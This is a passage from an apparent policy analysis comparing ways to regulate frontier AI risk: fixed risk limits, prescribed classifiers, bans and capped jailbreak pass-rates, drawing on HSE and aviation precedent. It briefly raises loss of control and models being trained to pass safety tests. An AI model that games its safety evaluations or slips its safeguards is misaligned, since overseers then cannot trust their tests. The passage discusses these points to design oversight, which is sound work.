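| Precautionary ban | One plausible route to serious harm | Little | No, unless the regulator weighs what people lose | Everyone loses the benefits |

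Fixed limits require the most knowledge of the risk. American aviation rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can estimate such chances from the known failure rates of parts. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest using a risk limit to decide which model abilities should trigger stronger protection, and then testing for those abilities. Developers would no longer have to calculate a probability before each release, but somebody would still have to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Collman and colleagues add that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, since users may later get more out of it.

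A regulator could prescribe classifiers if it had good evidence that they work, even if it didn't know how many people attempt biological attacks. An inspector could easily check that a developer had them. HSE thinks detailed rules may suit new hazards, because they make companies act consistently. It also thinks that an approved code, which lets a company use an equally good alternative, suits technology that is developing quickly. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. But detailed rules risk locking in safety measures too early, as Koessler and colleagues note of AI regulation generally. Rules that ignore cost can also require too much. HSE gives the example of making furniture manufacturers keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory.

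Regulators need to know the least about probability when they impose a ban. British regulations of 1967 banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes easily from solid to vapour and is therefore very hard to contain. Regulators did not have to predict the number of cancers, and they could define the substance exactly. A ban on dangerous AI models would need a similarly clear boundary. The computing power used in training is easy to measure and forecast, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect guide to risk. HSE considers a ban when it cannot find control measures that it trusts to work in practice, or when nothing will overcome society's objections to the risk. Loss of control comes closer to meeting the first condition than misuse does, since developers have fewer finished safeguards against it.

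Regulators have also set exposure limits for some substances that cause cancer or asthma, even though scientists could not identify a harmless level. Under the rules that HSE described in 2001, regulators set a maximum at the level that was reasonably practicable for the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. Employers then had to reduce exposure as far below that maximum as was reasonably practicable. An AI regulator could similarly cap the share of dangerous test requests that get past a model's safeguards, without estimating the number of attackers. It would need tests that developers could not easily train their models to pass. A cap lenient enough for the model that was hardest to protect would be too lenient for most others, so their developers would still have to use the cost test to decide how far below the cap to go.
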